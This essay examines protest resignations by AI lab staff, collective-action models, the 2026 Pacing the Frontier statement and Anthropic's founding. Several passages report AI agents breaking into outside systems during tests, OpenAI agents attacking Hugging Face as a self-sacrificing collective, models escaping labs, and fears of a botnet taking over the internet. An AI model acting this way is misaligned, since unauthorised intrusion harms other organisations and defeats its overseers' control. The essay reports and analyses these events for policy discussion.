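David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned at the start of October 2026 and gave his reasons in The Atlantic. He argued that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, and that this no longer works when its AI can go rogue during testing, as it had that summer. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its testing systems, improving live monitoring and working more with outside testers. It also shelved a model launch that week, but it did so because the model had failed the company's own safety tests.

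Robinson came closest to giving regulators something to use, since they already know how to inspect a nuclear plant. Nobody has shown that his resignation changed a decision at OpenAI, or that Sharma's or Hitzig's changed one at the companies they left. It is also unclear how much money they gave up. A researcher who leaves after several years with most of her shares vested may be as sincere as one who forfeits everything, but outsiders have less evidence of her sincerity.

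### Jacob Coxon's seven posts

Jacob Coxon, aged 27, announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X on the evening of 8 September 2026. He had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought that OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but believed nobody else would behave responsibly, so they had to reach superintelligence first.

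*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post that goes through the thread, reports that Coxon also wrote that AI executives choose measured words for the press and express fear in private. He argued that no private company should launch the final stage of AI development from its own Slack, the workplace chat service. He suggested that a remedy might require costly steps such as a temporary ban on making models more capable. He also asked researchers at the labs whether they should keep their heads down because the work was "happening anyway", or use the moment to call for different conditions.

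The Anthropic stock he forfeited was two months from starting to vest, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, and the size of the grant isn't public. He still held OpenAI equity, so he had a financial stake in one of the two companies he attacked. Even so, few people give up stock in a company that is about to go public unless they believe what they're saying.

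Coxon was much less senior than Leike or Hinton. By his own account he had worked at Anthropic for four months, though Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, gives about six weeks, or a few months at most. He worked on capabilities, so he had seen how quickly models were improving, but he had no special view of how executives weighed safety against speed. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. He feared it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. He also thought colleagues sometimes used an excessive fear of OpenAI and China to justify pressing on.

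That admission limits what an outsider can learn from his resignation. Coxon was predicting what competition would do to Anthropic, and he did not claim to have caught it doing anything wrong. His sacrifice shows that he believed the prediction, but it is much weaker evidence about whether Anthropic was more careless in September 2026 than the public already thought.

His description of a race gained some support on the day of his posts when, Nolan reported, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently paused some training while they investigated cases of their models breaking into other organisations' systems. A company may have good reasons to resume work after an investigation, but the timing made it harder to argue that the summer's events had slowed the labs down.

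### Why these posts travelled so far

Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that more than 100 million people had seen the posts by the next morning. By 13 September the first post had 169 million views and 164,000 reposts. Leike's had drawn 6.1 million views and Sharma's about 1 million. Views on X do not measure how many people read and understood a message, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

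Nothing in Coxon's resignation message was new enough to explain the attention it received. paddo credits the replies, because when others had resigned earlier, their former colleagues had mostly stayed silent. This time, three Anthropic safety researchers responded in support. Evan Hubinger wrote within hours that Coxon was right about what people at Anthropic believed, Samuel Marks also backed Coxon, and Joe Benton called the account "broadly accurate". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the time called for extreme caution, and two members of OpenAI's safety staff said in a personal capacity that the labs should slow down.

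Others pointed to the public mood. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, argued that people had become scared enough to believe an old message. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, cited the news that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, which gave people a concrete example of AI doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. She also cited worries about jobs and data centres. Coxon gave interviews from the first day, and the singer Sheryl Crow told her Instagram followers to take him seriously.

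Both explanations are plausible, and the evidence doesn't distinguish between them. Coxon resigned after a summer of AI break-ins and had the public support of colleagues still at the lab, while Leike and Sharma had neither advantage. Someone who plans to leave can't control the news, but she can try to arrange support, for example by asking colleagues she trusts beforehand whether they would confirm her account.

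Hubinger and Marks confirmed only part of what Coxon had said. They agreed that people at Anthropic believe AI could kill everyone and that no reliable method of aligning superintelligence exists. Hubinger also said that Anthropic was trying its best, which is hard to reconcile with Coxon's charge that it was acting irresponsibly. Benton's phrase covered more but was vaguer.

Their support was therefore good evidence that talk of extinction was not a marketing trick, because several employees with no obvious interest in frightening customers had vouched for it. But it did little to show whether Anthropic was more reckless than its rivals, since its staff might have written the same replies even if the company was careful.

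### Politicians take up the warning

Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing out-of-control models. Lichtenberg judged the response more immediate and more bipartisan than the response to the earlier warnings. One House Democrat told Solender (2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*) that Congress should "act with urgency".

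The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon with getting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to support the same bill. That would be a political effect, but a bill with their support is still far from becoming law. Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on legislation to pause AI development before Coxon resigned, and Coxon probably helped him more by creating an audience for it than by supplying the idea.

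Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward, and she asked Coxon to testify at a hearing on 5 October about a package of AI bills. Representatives of some of the largest AI companies were to appear at the same hearing, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Four weeks earlier he had been a junior employee, and few legislators would have had any reason to invite him. A researcher who resigns publicly can lose influence inside a lab but gain an audience outside it, at least for a while.

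### Amodei agrees and proposes a slower pace

Amodei told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The day before, he had published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for the industry to slow down. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, acting as what he described as a fanatically devoted collective, with some sacrificing themselves for the group. He feared that in as little as six to twelve months a similar group might take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

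His answer was pacing, or slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to study how to align current models. He proposed three steps. First, each frontier lab would give outside evaluators continuing access. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help to do this, because the law restricts some kinds of cooperation between competitors. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

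Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. A team from an organisation such as METR would work inside the company with access much like an employee's. The team would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared this with banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

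If Anthropic carries it out fully, this commitment could make up for a weakness of public resignations. Outsiders hear from someone who resigns once, at a moment she chooses, and have to guess what the lab was like before and after. Embedded evaluators could watch continuously and would not have to give up their careers to say that something was wrong. But unless a contract or law settles the matter, the company controls whom it lets in and what they can publish. Evaluators who depend on its goodwill may become as cautious as the officials James Thomson observed during the Vietnam War.

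paddo is harsher, and argues that Amodei's agreement cost him nothing and changed nothing. Coxon had raised a temporary ban on making models more capable, while Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Coxon had objected to private companies making such decisions, and Anthropic was still deciding its own pace. On this reading, Amodei accepted the warning and then repeated the argument that Coxon had resigned over, that a careful company must stay at the frontier.

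This criticism is right about the disagreement but too quick to call the response empty. Letting outsiders watch how a company trains its models is a real concession for a business with valuable secrets, though a much smaller one than Coxon wanted. An employee who wins her chief executive's agreement should look at which decisions will change as a result. Anthropic had promised more inspection, and a slower pace only if others joined in.

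### What had followed by December

Altman backed the pacing plan, so by early October the heads of both companies that Coxon had criticised were asking for the industry to slow down. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that the chief executives' statements had added to the surge of attention that Coxon began. Later issues of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported on a US-China dialogue, talks between companies about auditing one another, and a White House accord that six companies signed.

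The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on AI risk and so is not a neutral source, reported in its newsletter that the November midterm elections favoured candidates who backed AI regulation. Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that strong federal legislation had become much more likely. By early December, Congress had not passed a pause, Anthropic had sold shares to the public, and both companies had released stronger models.

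So Coxon could point to a lot of discussion, one definite commitment from his former employer and a friendlier Congress to come. His warning had plainly not deterred investors from backing Anthropic.

### What the critics get right

Some critics thought the posts looked like a campaign. The Wall Street Journal ran an exclusive interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and three AI policy accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes of its posting. The timing is good evidence that he prepared the launch with other people, but it does little to show that he was lying. Organisations routinely give journalists stories in advance to publish at an agreed time, and someone with one chance to be heard would be foolish not to plan it. Critics also made claims about who funds AI safety advocacy, but these had weaker support and would not explain why people still employed at both labs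 backed him.

A different suspicion is that the warning helped the companies. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that predictions of extinction can advertise how powerful the technology is. Tenbarge saw a campaign by billionaires to profit from panic. Coxon had tried to head off this suspicion by writing that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and his forfeited stock makes a personal sales motive unlikely. But a sincere warning can still work as an advertisement. An investor who hears that Anthropic's models may soon be able to hack anything could conclude that the company is dangerous, or that its shares are undervalued. Researchers who resign in public should expect some people to treat their warnings as a reason to invest.

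The complaint about evidence is stronger. Forlini wanted emails, screenshots or examples of executives ignoring a warning, and wrote that Coxon had not named a project to shut down or a new law to pass. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting" and feared that general alarm would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not really a whistleblower, because he had revealed no private information about either company.

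Krietzberg's description seems accurate, and it partly answers Forlini. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, so he may have had no damning document about Anthropic to publish. If he had one about either company, publishing it could have exposed him to a lawsuit, because California's SB 53 doesn't expressly protect someone who goes to the press. He could still have described in general terms how a lab decides to start a large training run and who can stop it. That would have helped legislators more than another statement that the danger is serious.

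He suggested one measure, the temporary ban, but didn't say who would impose it, how long it would last or which models it would cover. Robinson's comparison with nuclear plants was a more useful guide to policy. Forlini thought the vagueness could help in one way, because other employees may find it easier to speak if they don't think they must first prove a case. She also credited Coxon for giving up his stock.

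His critics did not stress that vagueness also makes a lab's response hard to judge. A lab can respond to a general warning by agreeing with it, as Amodei did, and nobody can easily say whether the agreement was enough. If a researcher makes a specific demand when resigning, people can later check whether the lab met it.

### How much Coxon caused

Much of what happened after 8 September had started earlier. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that in July the break-in at Hugging Face came to light and a public letter called for control over the pace of AI development. More than 1,100 employees of frontier labs signed a statement that month asking the US government to support tools for pacing development. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. Pachocki published his concerns in the same week as Coxon's posts.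 Anthropic had also recently said it was putting safety ahead of speed where the two conflict.

Amodei gave two reasons, faster self-improvement and the Hugging Face attack, and did not cite Coxon's resignation. Both reasons also date from the summer. Anthropic was probably already working on its three-step plan, since it would be surprising if the company had designed it, and agreed to let outsiders into its training process, in the four days between the thread and the essay. The posts may have brought the announcement forward or made it harder for other executives to stay silent, but people outside Anthropic can't tell.

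It is easier to credit Coxon with the attention. His posts set off a surge of public interest overnight, and neither the summer's incidents nor the July statement had led to a comparable one. But attention lowers the risk only if it changes what somebody does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that embedded evaluators at Anthropic would remove 10 units of risk, and that the company had an 80% chance of committing to them in the autumn without Coxon and a 90% chance with him. He would deserve credit for 1 unit. Crediting him with all 10 would assume that the company had no chance of making the commitment without him.

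For a capabilities researcher, the choice between staying and leaving hardly depends on that figure. The hypothetical researcher in the earlier formula removes 0.85 units of risk just by stopping work, so leaving is still better than staying if her public warning achieves nothing. Staying would be better only if the warning added more than 0.85 units of risk, perhaps by producing the terrible policy that Lorenz feared. Coxon was a recent recruit in pretraining with little influence over his employer's decisions, so his case for leaving looks strong whether or not his posts changed anything. Whether he was right to leave publicly depends on whether the attention did more good than harm, and the politicians' responses suggest that it probably did.

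A public warning has to achieve much more to justify a safety researcher's resignation. In the first invented case, staying scored 1.8 units better than leaving, assuming that whatever the researcher did outside the lab would remove 2 units of risk. Her warning and her next job would together have to remove more than 3.8 units for leaving to be better. Robinson, Leike and Sharma all gave up safety work, so they had more lost work to make up for than Coxon did, even if they forfeited less money.

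Coxon, Leike and Sharma could not have known how many people their posts would reach. Coxon's first post had roughly 28 times as many views as Leike's and about 170 times as many as Sharma's, though its message was no more specific than Leike's. A researcher considering a public resignation will naturally remember the most widely seen post. If her decision depends on reaching an audience that large, she should probably assume that she won't reach one.

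## When many employees act together

A lab that can quickly replace one researcher would struggle to replace half its pretraining staff, so a resignation does more good when others leave too. A researcher's best choice therefore depends on what she expects her colleagues to do. A capabilities researcher at Anthropic wrote in a 2025 forum discussion that they would probably quit if large numbers of people at rival labs felt the same way, but saw no sign of such a group.

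### How one person can start or stop a cascade

The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled choices of this kind in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before she will. This is the point where the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks for her.

In his example, 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 acts without waiting for anyone. That is enough for the person with threshold 1, those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 act. If the second person's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the first person would still act, but nobody would be willing to go second, so the other 99 would do nothing. This change raises the average threshold only from 49.50 to 49.51.

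Suppose these people are researchers deciding whether to resign. In the second group only one resigns, but all 100 would have left if one of the others had been slightly bolder. An outsider who saw that single resignation would probably conclude that the other 99 were content.

Real people behave less predictably than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can make the result less sensitive to such small differences. Suppose each of the 99 remaining researchers has a 1% chance of resigning in a given month for reasons of her own. There is a 63% chance that at least one will resign that month, and that second resignation restarts the chain.

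*What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (Slee, 2012) criticises commentators' frequent use of cascade models to explain the Arab Spring. Nobody can observe people's thresholds for joining in beforehand, and afterwards one can find a set of thresholds to fit almost any outcome. Cascade models are better at explaining why collective action surprises people than at predicting when it will happen.

### Why colleagues misjudge one another

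In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran offers a reason people know so little about each other's thresholds. Social pressure can lead them to misrepresent what they want, which he calls "preference falsification." Everyone who hides an unpopular view makes it look rarer, which gives the next person more reason to hide it. Once a few people speak, others who were almost willing to do so find it less risky, and opinion can appear to change overnight. Kuran used this idea to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised even many participants.

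Lab employees risk much less than East European dissidents did, but they may misjudge their colleagues in the same way. In the 2025 discussion, a safety researcher said they would be shocked if more than 50 lab employees publicly called for every lab, including their own, to shut down. Another participant thought that even a dozen respected people at one lab doing so could make the opinion easier for others to express.

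Employees may also stay quiet because they disagree. Some lab employees in the discussion opposed a ban because they thought it was politically hopeless or would deprive people of AI's benefits. An organiser who assumes that every quiet colleague secretly agrees will overestimate how many would follow.

### When voting beats leaving

*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares the two strategies mathematically for investors and consumers who want companies to pollute less. In the model, a firm can pay a cost *d* to avoid doing harm *h* to the world, so it should clean up if *h* is greater than *d*. The harm is spread so widely that no single person notices her share. But some people are socially responsible, meaning they give their own welfare a weight of 1 and other people's a weight *λ* between 0 and 1.

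For these investors, voice means a binding shareholder vote. An investor who owns a fraction 1/*r* of the firm bears that fraction of the cost, and she votes to clean up if:

λ × [h − (1 − 1/r) × d] > d/r

If she owns a tiny part of the firm, the right-hand side is close to zero. She then votes to clean up whenever *h* is greater than *d*, even if she cares about other people only slightly. A majority of such investors is enough to produce the best outcome for society.

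The paper illustrates this with a 1984 decision by the chemical company DuPont. For $19 million, DuPont could have incinerated a toxic chemical instead of polluting the Ohio River with it, which had a social cost of $350 million. Incineration would have cost the Bronfman family, which owned about 20% of DuPont, $3.8 million. A family in that position would prefer to pollute unless it gave other people's welfare at least about 1% of the weight it gave its own. An investor with $500,000 spread across the whole American stock market would have lost 19 cents. The paper presents no evidence that the Bronfmans took part in the decision.

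Exit means selling the shares or boycotting the product, which lowers the firm's market value and may push its managers to clean up. But selfish people buy more of the cheaper shares or goods and undo part of the effect. Each person who leaves takes a personal loss for a benefit that everyone shares. Nobody leaves unless the most responsible people are willing to pay most of the cost of the clean-up by themselves. A vote avoids this problem because the losing side has to pay too.

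Exit works better than voice if most investors are purely selfish, because they would vote against any clean-up. Even then, exit doesn't generally produce the best outcome, and it can make society worse off by pushing firms into clean-ups that cost more than the harm they prevent.

Broccardo and colleagues regard a boycott by workers as similar to one by consumers. When employees leave a lab, the replacements it hires correspond to the people who buy what boycotting consumers give up. But the strategy that does best in the model requires a vote, and employees have no vote on what their lab trains. Even Anthropic's employee shares carry votes only on limited matters.

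Giving staff a vote might not produce the same result either. The voters in the model own a tiny part of each firm, while many lab employees have most of their wealth in one company. If a slowdown cut the value of the average Anthropic employee's $43.9 million in equity by 10%, she would lose $4.4 million, so her position is closer to the Bronfmans' than to the small investor's. A firm in the model also loses no sales to rivals by cleaning up, whereas a lab that slows down may lose both customers and its technical lead. Its staff would therefore have good reason to want a rule that covered every lab.

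### The staff revolt at OpenAI

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff overturned their board's decision to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, even though they had no vote. A non-profit board controlled the company at the time, and its primary duty was to humanity, not to investors. The board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November, saying that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that it had lost confidence in him. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned the same day.

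By Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, had offered Altman and Brockman jobs running a new AI research team. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured the staff that there were jobs for all of them. Even Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had removed Altman, signed it. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return with a new board, which kept only one of those four.

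Microsoft's offer removed most of the usual drawbacks of leaving. Employees who moved together would have kept their colleagues and a well-paid job, and Microsoft already had rights to much of OpenAI's technology. OpenAI couldn't have replaced 700 people quickly enough, so its board would have controlled a company with almost no staff.

The staff also had money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. Helen Toner, a director who lost her seat, later said employees had been led to believe that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned. Many probably supported him sincerely, but once several hundred colleagues had signed, refusing would have been conspicuous, so the final count is a poor measure of how many cared strongly.

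The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the crisis for OpenAI, concluded in 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The crisis still matters to anyone who wants to slow a lab, because the staff defeated a board that was supposed to be able to overrule commercial interests. Employees could use the same threat against a board that tried to delay a dangerous model.

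A group that wanted a slowdown would lack most of the advantages OpenAI's staff had. It would probably be asking people to accept lower share prices, and no rich company would be waiting to hire them all for the same work. Google's staff made the company give up Project Maven in 2018, but that was one contract, not Google's main business.

### What the Pacing the Frontier statement asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the largest joint statement by lab employees, appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems. It warns that labs may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. It says that society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone.

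Their single request is for the US government to back an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" as AI systems take over the work of developing AI.

*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the letter had 1,134 signatures at its launch, and the total soon reached 1,171. The signatories worked at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Thinking Machines. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI (Jakub Pachocki), Meta AI (Shengjia Zhao) and Thinking Machines (John Schulman), as well as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. Jan Leike, who had publicly criticised OpenAI when he left it in 2024, also signed.

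The signatories did not ask anyone to pause or slow down at that point, and they did not promise to do anything themselves. Stan describes the aim as making sure the option to pace exists later. Some signatories wanted more. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a comment calling for coordination to slow what he called a "deadly race", and Schulman hoped labs would start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

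Schulman also wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge". Kuran's theory suggests why that matters. A researcher at Meta who worries about automated research now knows that her chief scientist does too, and that her colleagues have had the chance to learn this. She can raise the subject at work with less fear of seeming eccentric.

But the signatures are weak evidence of how many people would give anything up, because Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter and their employees took almost no risk by signing. The total is also small compared with the workforce. Even if all 1,171 signatories had worked at Anthropic, they would have been only about 22% of the roughly 5,300 people it employed by November.

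### What labs and governments did next

OpenAI told CNN that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Meta declined to comment, and Google didn't immediately respond. In August OpenAI announced that it would slow the development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns, which were a reason to slow that particular model with or without the letter.

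*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) recounts how Amodei, Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September, four days after Coxon's resignation. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, dared the companies to slow down voluntarily instead of waiting for the government. Amodei had already named a limit in his essay, arguing that Chinese projects would pull ahead if American labs slowed by more than their lead over them.

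The White House accord of 29 September did not give the July signatories what they had asked for. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. These measures may reveal when a lab is careless, but they don't limit how fast it improves its models. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

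Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, became another obstacle. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX (which now owns xAI) and Google in September, alleging that their public agreement to "pace the frontier" illegally restrained competition. AI companies then asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

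Others outside the administration share that suspicion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose another way to organise safety talks. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, report that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote in response to Amodei's essay that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere competes with those labs, but the worry is reasonable, since a limit on progress could also protect whoever is ahead. Altman thought OpenAI could work on safety without waiting for an exemption. Lawyers have not settled how much cooperation is already legal, and in November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a joint slowdown needed special protection.

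Amodei made more detailed proposals that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which set out principles for legislation and the voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists five principles in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), including embedded evaluators and a "speed limit" to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving themselves. Such a law could work like a vote in *Exit versus Voice*, because every American lab would have to share the burden, including those that opposed it.

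### Promising to stop if others stop

Employees who don't want to wait for a law could make a conditional pledge. Each would promise to stop capabilities work, or to resign, only if enough others made the same promise. Crowdfunding sites work similarly when they charge backers only if a project reaches its target.

A pledge can succeed where Granovetter's second group got stuck. Suppose all 100 people give their thresholds to a lawyer in confidence. If everyone acted, each would have 99 companions, enough for even the most reluctant, so the lawyer can tell them all to act at once and nobody has to go second. Confidentiality also deals with the problem Kuran described, because the employer learns no names unless the pledge takes effect.

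Acting together could also remove the fear of being replaced or of handing the lead to a worse lab. A capabilities researcher might stay because she believes her lab is the most careful, and that her work adds 2 units of risk but removes 3 by keeping a reckless rival out of the lead. If enough of the rival's researchers stopped too, her work would no longer remove those 3 units and would only add risk. A conditional pledge would let her keep working until that happens, and she would lose little if it never does.

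No group of frontier lab employees appears to have announced such a pledge. The 2023 letter from OpenAI's staff was similar in form, since the signatories threatened to leave together unless the board met their terms. OpenAI itself promised in its 2018 charter that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it. But OpenAI kept the power to judge when that condition was met.

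Under American law most employees can resign whenever they like, together or separately. Stopping work without resigning is riskier. Federal labour law protects joint action over working conditions, but it excludes supervisors and may not cover a protest about a product's danger to the public. Even in a lawful strike over pay, an employer can hire permanent replacements. And if executives joined a pledge across several labs, someone could challenge it as an agreement between competitors, as the September plaintiffs did with the chief executives' statements.

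Some people would find the promise much harder to keep than others. A researcher in the United States on an H-1B work visa generally has up to 60 days after her job ends to find another sponsor, change her status or leave the country. Others would lose millions of dollars in unvested shares. A court would be unlikely to make anyone resign, so the organisers would have to rely on reputation or on money that signatories deposited in advance. Many people might still back out. The Free State Project, a libertarian campaign, asked people to pledge to move to New Hampshire once 20,000 had signed. It reached that number in 2016, but six years later only about 6,000 had moved. Broccardo and colleagues also note that exit becomes even less effective if people can't commit to it or can't see who else has left.

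The organisers of a pledge would have to choose its trigger carefully. If it took effect once 500 researchers across three labs had signed, 400 of them might come from the most careful lab, which would then lose its lead to the others. A separate minimum for each lab would prevent this, but the whole plan would then fail if too few researchers signed at the least worried lab. Chinese labs would probably remain outside the plan.

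A walkout will also delay labs less as AI systems take over more of the research, because labs will need fewer people to keep going. OpenAI's staff could threaten their board in 2023 because nobody else could do their work.

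## Founding a rival lab: the argument and its record

Colleagues who resign together can keep working together, as Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen others did when they left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. They thought a careful company at the front of the field could lower the risk from everyone's AI, including OpenAI's. Anthropic's record over nearly six years is the best test of that idea so far.

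### Why the founders left OpenAI

In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a public interview from early 2025, Amodei said his group left OpenAI because of two beliefs. The first was the scaling hypothesis, that fairly simple AI systems improve at almost every mental task when developers train them with more data and computing power. OpenAI's leaders largely accepted it. The second was that such an important technology called for great care, and the group didn't think the leaders took that seriously.

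In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (November 2024), Amodei denied the common explanations that the group left OpenAI over its deal with Microsoft or because it disliked selling products. He had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself. He was blunter in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a Bloomberg interview, where he said he left because he could not trust people whose values were not what they claimed. He said disagreements about safety would not have been enough to make him leave, since Anthropic's staff disagree with him too.

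*Empire of AI* (2025), a book about OpenAI, supports the safety explanation. It describes a fundamental disagreement between Anthropic's founders and OpenAI's executives, including Sam Altman, over how seriously to take the risk that AI could devastate civilisation.

Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of The Wall Street Journal interviewed current and former employees of both companies and found personal reasons as well. In their account, which To Vima republished in 2026, Amodei and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman fought for years. Amodei kept Brockman off the project that produced the GPT models, and resented getting too little credit for his own work. He also came to believe that Altman had made conflicting promises to him and Brockman. Some quarrels did concern principle. When Brockman suggested in 2017 that OpenAI could sell artificial general intelligence to the nuclear powers on the UN Security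 Council, including Russia and China, Amodei thought the idea was close to treason and considered quitting.

Altman went to Amodei's house in late 2020 to ask him to stay. Amodei replied that to stay, he would have to report directly to the board, and that he couldn't work with Brockman. So he had not quite given up on changing OpenAI from inside, but he wanted far more power to do it. In his last weeks at OpenAI, he wrote a memo that divided AI companies into those that mainly sell products and those that mainly serve the public good. His ideal was 75% public good and 25% market.

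Amodei's harshest statements about OpenAI's leaders date from years when Anthropic and OpenAI were fierce competitors, and Hagey and Jin report that Anthropic's internal brand strategy casts it as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals. He therefore benefits from describing OpenAI's leaders as dishonest, though neither that benefit nor any resentment he feels makes the description wrong. This doesn't settle whether founding Anthropic did good, but the founders' characters matter because their plan relies on them to stay careful even when doing so hurts the company.

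### Whether someone else would have built it

Supporters of founding a careful rival argue, roughly, that powerful AI is coming whatever one group of researchers does, and that a careful company would build safer systems than a careless one. They say the company needs to work with the most advanced models to do useful safety research and to have influence. They also expect competitors to copy the practices that bring it staff and customers, and the company to remain careful while competing with them. If any of these claims is wrong, the founders may have done little more than add a competitor.

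In his September 2026 essay, Amodei argues that refusing to build AI would either deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because new technologies develop where investment goes and regulation can redirect investment. A founder who raises billions for another lab also helps bring about the future he calls unavoidable.

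Another reason for doubt is Amodei's own claim on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a single-digit number of people had driven all of AI forward by realising that larger models would work better. If that is right, powerful AI might have come noticeably later without them. But GPT-3 already existed when Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and OpenAI had strong reasons to build a successor. By 2021 it was therefore fairly safe to claim that someone would build powerful AI, though how soon was still an open question.

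### What a careful company can achieve alone

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei argues that the danger of AI development depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the view that developing AI is a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

Care may not be enough, since Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, as Hubinger acknowledged. Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems during tests in 2026, though Amodei considers those incidents less severe than OpenAI's. There is better evidence that care helps prevent misuse. Since May 2025 Anthropic has run filters that block requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons, and it has made them hard to get around. That is a real gain, but it is little evidence that the company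 could control an AI system much smarter than its staff.

A safer company may not lower the total risk. Amodei told Fridman that for some dangers it doesn't matter if three companies out of five are safe when the other two aren't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five labs each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 9.6%. If a sixth lab opens with only a 1% chance, the total rises to 10.5%. To offset the risk it adds, the newcomer would have to get each of the other five to cut its risk from 2% to about 1.8%. It could also reduce the danger they pose by taking business from them. This example leaves out any effect on the speed of the race, but it shows how much the founders' case depends on changing other companies.

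### Whether the company has to be at the frontier

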